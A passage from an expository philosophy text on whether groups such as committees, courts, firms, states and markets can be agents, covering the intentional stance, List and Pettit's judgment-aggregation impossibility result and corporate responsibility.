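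Guala compares her with a university committee whose three members rank three job candidates in Condorcet's pattern and vote on two candidates at a time. The committee's preferences are circular in the same way, but for a different reason. The buyer is saving mental effort, so presenting the cars differently might help her. Presenting the candidates differently wouldn't help the committee, because each member has already ranked them consistently, so the university would have to change the voting rule.

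If the buyer can be an agent despite having circular preferences, then circular preferences alone don't show that the committee isn't one. We need another way to tell whether choices come from an agent.

### What does a utility function describe?

Whether fitting a utility function makes a group an agent may depend on what the function's numbers stand for. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare the behaviourist view that the numbers only redescribe behaviour with the mentalist view that they describe something that, like electrons, is real even though we can't observe it directly.

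Dietrich and List defend mentalism against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for "mindless economics" in 2008. Economists might have good reasons to use only choices as evidence, but it wouldn't follow that their theories are only about choices. Archaeologists use broken pots as evidence of how people lived. Researchers in other sciences provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require. Economists' best theories of choice require preferences and beliefs, so Dietrich and List think economists should accept those too.

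The disagreement between behaviourists and mentalists matters when several explanations fit the same choices. Erna, who declined the last apple in the basket, may have been following a rule of politeness, seeking her host's approval, or acting on complicated preferences over combinations of fruit and settings. A behaviourist thinks there is no further question about which explanation is right once they all predict the same choices. A mentalist can try to find out by asking her or watching what she does in other situations.

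On the behaviourist reading, a group can have a utility function under the same conditions as a person. Postwar American consumption satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), so the United States had a utility function, at least for consumer goods. A marble in a bowl also has a utility function in this sense, so having one tells us very little about whether a group is an agent.

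The mentalist reading requires more of a group, but it doesn't require a brain. According to Dietrich and List, beliefs and preferences are defined at least partly by their roles. Beliefs represent the world, and preferences motivate action. A hospital's published priorities might play the role of preferences if managers consult them when they hire staff and buy equipment. If managers ignore them and fund whichever department complains most, the published priorities aren't the hospital's preferences, even if a utility function fits its spending.

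A mentalist also needn't hold that real preferences fit a utility function. Dietrich and List deny that every economic theory should describe people as maximising something, and suggest that a more complex system of constraints might describe them better. A committee with gaps in its preferences could therefore have real preferences.

The better reading may depend on how we use the theory. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic reading is preferable for describing behaviour, but that we need the behaviouristic one when we use the theory to say how people should choose. We can warn the library council that its votes go in a circle without deciding whether it has a mind. To explain why it keeps choosing expensive sites, we need to know what drives its decisions.

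Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should read the preferences in decision theory behaviourally. This reading would suit groups quite well, since an economist could summarise a ministry's choices as preferences, and a historian could then explain those choices by what the ministers feared and hoped for.

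Guala takes preferences to be dispositions to choose, given certain beliefs, and rejects both behaviourism and mentalism. He imagines that Tony and Vincent go to the same pizzeria, Tony because he believes his favourite is closed and Vincent because he likes this one best. Their behaviour is the same but their preferences differ, so preferences can't just be behaviour. The cause of a disposition is usually psychological in a person, but in a group it may be a rule. Vincent and Margie's family spends half of every holiday in the mountains, which Vincent prefers, and half by the sea, which Margie prefers. The household prefers this split, although neither of them does, and we can explain its preference by the rule they agreed on.

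Guala thinks calling a group's preferences mental would be useful only if a single science could explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, and he doubts that one will. He accepts that a committee's preferences can be real and can explain what it does, but he objects mainly to treating them as a subject for psychology.

### Predicting a system by its aims

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett observes that most opponents of a chess computer predict its next move better by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then looking for its best move, than by studying its circuits or program. He calls this taking the intentional stance. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way really does have beliefs and desires.

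This gives us a reason to exclude trivial cases. Dennett imagines someone who says that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew it would. Likewise, anyone who knows about gravity can predict where the marble will go without attributing desires to it.

The intentional stance works well for some groups. Suppose someone wants to know whether a supermarket chain will open a shop near a new housing estate. If she assumes that the chain wants profit and knows where people are moving, she can predict that it will open one. If a rival gets there first, she can predict that the chain will look for another site. She doesn't need to know who sits on its board, and her predictions may still hold after every director has left.

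In *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005), the philosopher and economist Don Ross builds on Dennett to argue that an economic agent needn't be a person, and that people aren't even the best examples. An insect pursues the same few aims all its life, so it comes close to the chooser in an economics textbook. A person's tastes change, and she has to bargain with herself over what to do now and what to leave for later, so over a lifetime she is in some ways more like a country than an insect.

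Ross's view weakens one common argument against groups as agents. If a country's choices this decade don't fit the utility function that described it in the last one, the same may be true of any of its citizens. But "economic agent" is a technical term here, meaning roughly something whose choices fit a stable utility function. Knowing that a firm is an economic agent isn't enough to tell whether it can make a promise or deserve blame.

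### What an agent has to do

Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a different account in *Group Agency* (2011). They begin with a small robot that moves around a table covered with cylinders. Whenever it detects a cylinder lying on its side, it goes over and sets it upright. List and Pettit count the robot as a simple agent because it meets three conditions:

- Representation: it has states that depict how things are, such as which cylinders have fallen.
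- Motivation: it has states that specify how things should be, in this case with every cylinder upright.
- Action: it uses both to intervene when the world doesn't match what it is set to bring about.

The marble meets none of these conditions. It ends up at the bottom of the bowl, but nothing in it represents where the bottom is.

None of the conditions refers to a utility function. An agent can make mistakes or even contradict itself, as the car buyer does, as long as it works well enough in ordinary circumstances. But if its judgments often contradict each other, they can't guide its actions. This is a particular problem for groups, because a group's judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's judgments are consistent.

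### Three judges and a contract

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. In a standard version, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, he is liable if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
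| Judge Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Clarke | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's opinions are consistent. But if the court adopts the majority's view on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. Together these holdings conflict with the law, even though no judge rejected any part of it.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. For two or more people judging connected questions like these, no procedure satisfies all of the following:

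- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of consistent and complete opinions among the members.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are consistent and complete, so for each statement it accepts either the statement or its denial.
- Anonymity: every member's opinions count equally.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on what members think of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

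The case of the three judges shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a statement can depend only on how many judges accept it, and the same rule must apply to every statement. Suppose the court accepts any statement that exactly two judges accept. It then accepts that there was a contract, that it was breached and that the defendant is not liable, which contradict each other.

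Now suppose that exactly two judges are not enough. The court then doesn't accept that there was a contract, so it has to accept that there wasn't. Only Clarke believes that, so one judge must be enough. But then the court also has to accept that the defendant is liable, which only Adams believes, and it finds him liable under a contract that it says never existed. The court contradicts itself in both cases. A similar but longer argument covers larger groups.

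The theorem resembles Arrow's, but it concerns judgments rather than rankings. It implies that a group can be consistent only if it gives up one of the other conditions or leaves some questions open.

### How a court can agree with itself

The court could avoid this inconsistency by requiring more than a two-thirds majority for every judgment. It then couldn't accept all three conflicting statements, because at least one judge would have to accept all three too. But with only three judges, this means unanimity, and these judges aren't unanimous about anything. The court would have gaps in its judgments, much as the pizza committee had gaps in its preferences, and the claim would remain undecided.

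Another is the premise-based procedure, in which the judges vote only on the contract and the breach, and the court derives its verdict from the results. The court finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. This procedure gives up systematicity, because it treats liability differently from the other two questions. If the judges instead voted only on liability, the court would let the defendant off, but it would have no agreed reasons to offer the next court that hears a similar case.

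Under the premise-based procedure, we can't infer the court's verdict from the judges' opinions about liability alone. Suppose Clarke changes his mind and agrees with Baker that there was a contract but no breach. Two judges still oppose liability and one favours it, but a majority now denies the breach, so the court finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit think this gives a clear sense in which a group can have judgments of its own. The court's judgment on liability still depends entirely on what the judges think, but not only on what they think about liability.

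Judges can also manipulate the procedure. If Baker cares more about the verdict than about the reasons, she can pretend to doubt the contract. She and Clarke then outvote Adams on that question, and the defendant wins. Clarke could do the same by pretending to doubt the breach. A court can therefore have consistent judgments that don't reflect what its members believe.

A group that makes its decisions over many months also needs to keep track of them. In an example from Pettit, a political party votes against raising taxes in March, for more defence spending in June, and for more spending on everything else in September. Each majority could consist of people with sensible budgets:

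| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| Second member | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party | No | Yes | Yes |

The party has now promised to spend more on everything without raising the money.

List and Pettit suggest that such a group could treat each vote as provisional. In September, the chair would tell members that more spending on other things conflicts with what the party decided in March and June. They would then discuss which of the three positions to give up. Whichever they chose, the party would end up with a position that most of its members voted against. If they decided to raise taxes, for example, two of the three members would have to campaign for a tax rise they opposed.

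This feedback rule depends on good records and on members who will defend a policy they dislike. The council gave up a tram line with ten stops, and its successor accepted one with nine because nobody reminded it of the earlier decision. With the rule, a group can at least notice and correct its contradictions. Finding a utility function that fits the group's votes doesn't show that it can do this.

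### Firms, courts, states and markets

List and Pettit think many firms, courts, churches, political parties and states meet their conditions. These groups have procedures for forming judgments and goals, and officers whose job is to act on them. They also outlast their members. A state usually remains bound by a treaty after an election replaces the ministers who signed it, and a new judge normally consults the court's earlier decisions.

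A central bank is a fairly clear case of a group agent. The British government gives the Bank of England a target of 2% inflation. The bank's staff forecast inflation, a committee of nine votes on interest rates, and other staff carry out the decision. If inflation is likely to stay above the target, the committee can raise rates, and raise them again if that isn't enough. The bank therefore has a representation of the economy, a goal and a way of acting on both, much like the robot with its cylinders. Even if its preferences over some interest rates were inconsistent, it would still have a goal.

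On this account, a group can act together without being an agent. Four strangers who push a car out of the snow share an intention, but they have no further plans together once the car is moving. A state may also fail to be an agent. In a civil war, two armies may each claim to carry out its decisions. Even in peacetime, an environmental agency may pay 50 times as much to save a year of life as the road safety agency does. The government as a whole then has no settled view of what a year of life is worth, even though each agency may be an agent with a clear goal.

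Markets are harder to classify because they meet the first condition surprisingly well. If wheat becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who know nothing about the harvest use less of it. Traders can also profit from inconsistent betting prices, and their trades remove some of the inconsistencies. Nobody chairs the market, but it has something like the party's feedback rule.

It is much less clear that a market has a goal. If a thief takes half of Alice's peppers, she and Bob will trade again, but nothing will bring the old distribution back. The market reliably returns only to a state in which nobody can gain by further trade. That doesn't show that it has a goal, because the marble also returns to the same place when someone pushes it, and Alice and Bob can reach such a state without either of them, or any rule, aiming at it. Economists can predict a great deal about markets from supply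 and demand, and supposing that the market wants something adds little.

So markets probably don't meet List and Pettit's conditions, even when nobody can exploit them and a utility function fits their trades. The company that runs a stock exchange could easily be an agent, though, because it has directors, a budget and plans.

### Do only the members act?

Some critics deny that any group is an agent. The sociologist Max Weber held that only individual people perform actions with a meaning we can understand, and that social scientists should explain states and firms by what those people do. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that when we say a group believes or wants something, we are talking indirectly about its members.

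Quinton's claim is plausible for many groups. "The crowd wants the band to play another song" probably means that most of its members do. But "the court finds the defendant liable" can't mean that most of the judges think he is liable, because most of them think he isn't. Quinton could reply that the sentence is shorthand for a longer one, such as "these judges voted in certain ways under a rule they accept". This seems correct, and List and Pettit don't claim that a group has any power beyond what its members and their organisation give it.

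They still think it is often better to explain a group's actions by its own judgments and goals. Dietrich and List make a similar argument about minds and brains. If Franz goes to a café because he wants coffee and believes there is none at the office, something in his brain makes him go. But a complete description of his neurons would be a poor explanation of why he went, because he would have gone even if many of the details had been different. Similarly, the supermarket chain would probably have opened its new shop even if it had had a different board.

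But unlike a neuron, Judge Baker has aims of her own and can lie about the contract to get the verdict she wants. If we explain the court's decisions only by the court's judgments, we may overlook this. Treating the group as one agent explains its decisions best when its members have little reason to depart from their roles, and that can change from one case to the next.

The disagreement has practical consequences. In 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran it. The company's manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990 because English law then required prosecutors to prove the case against a senior person who could stand for the company, and they couldn't. Parliament changed the law in 2007 to let prosecutors rely on how a company's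 senior managers organised its work.

If only members act, the older law was right to look for a guilty person. Pettit argues that a company that can judge risks and respond to them may be responsible for failing to do so, even if no member deserves all the blame. Critics can fairly reply that a company can't go to prison, and that a fine may hurt shareholders and staff who had nothing to do with the ship. This is a good reason to punish guilty managers as well, but it doesn't settle whether the company did anything wrong.

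### More or less of an agent

Other critics allow that groups can be agents, but doubt that there is a sharp line between groups that are agents and groups that aren't. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared people with nations. A nation exists because its citizens live together in certain ways on its territory, and once we know all about how they do this, there is no further fact about whether it is still the same nation. Parfit thought that a person's identity over time is similar. We could take the same view of agency. Once we know how a group forms its judgments, whether it corrects contradictions, and how reliably it acts on its decisions, there may be nothing more to discover about whether it is an agent.

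Animals vary in these respects. Guala mentions experiments in which hermit crabs received electric shocks and were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. The crabs seem to weigh the shocks against the quality of the shell, which List and Pettit's robot doesn't do, but they can't examine their reasons as a court can. Groups vary at least as much. A married couple, for example, may agree on a budget every January but forget it by March.

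Agency may also not be a natural kind, meaning a category that exists in nature whatever our interests are. Gold is a natural kind because every sample has the same atomic structure, whereas a plant counts as a weed only if a gardener doesn't want it there. If agency is more like being a weed, whether a group counts as an agent could depend on why we want to know. Suppose a family business always pursues profit but keeps no records and breaks half of its promises. An investor may predict its behaviour well by treating it as an agent that wants money. A supplier who needs it to honour a five-year contract would do better to find out which family member is currently in charge.
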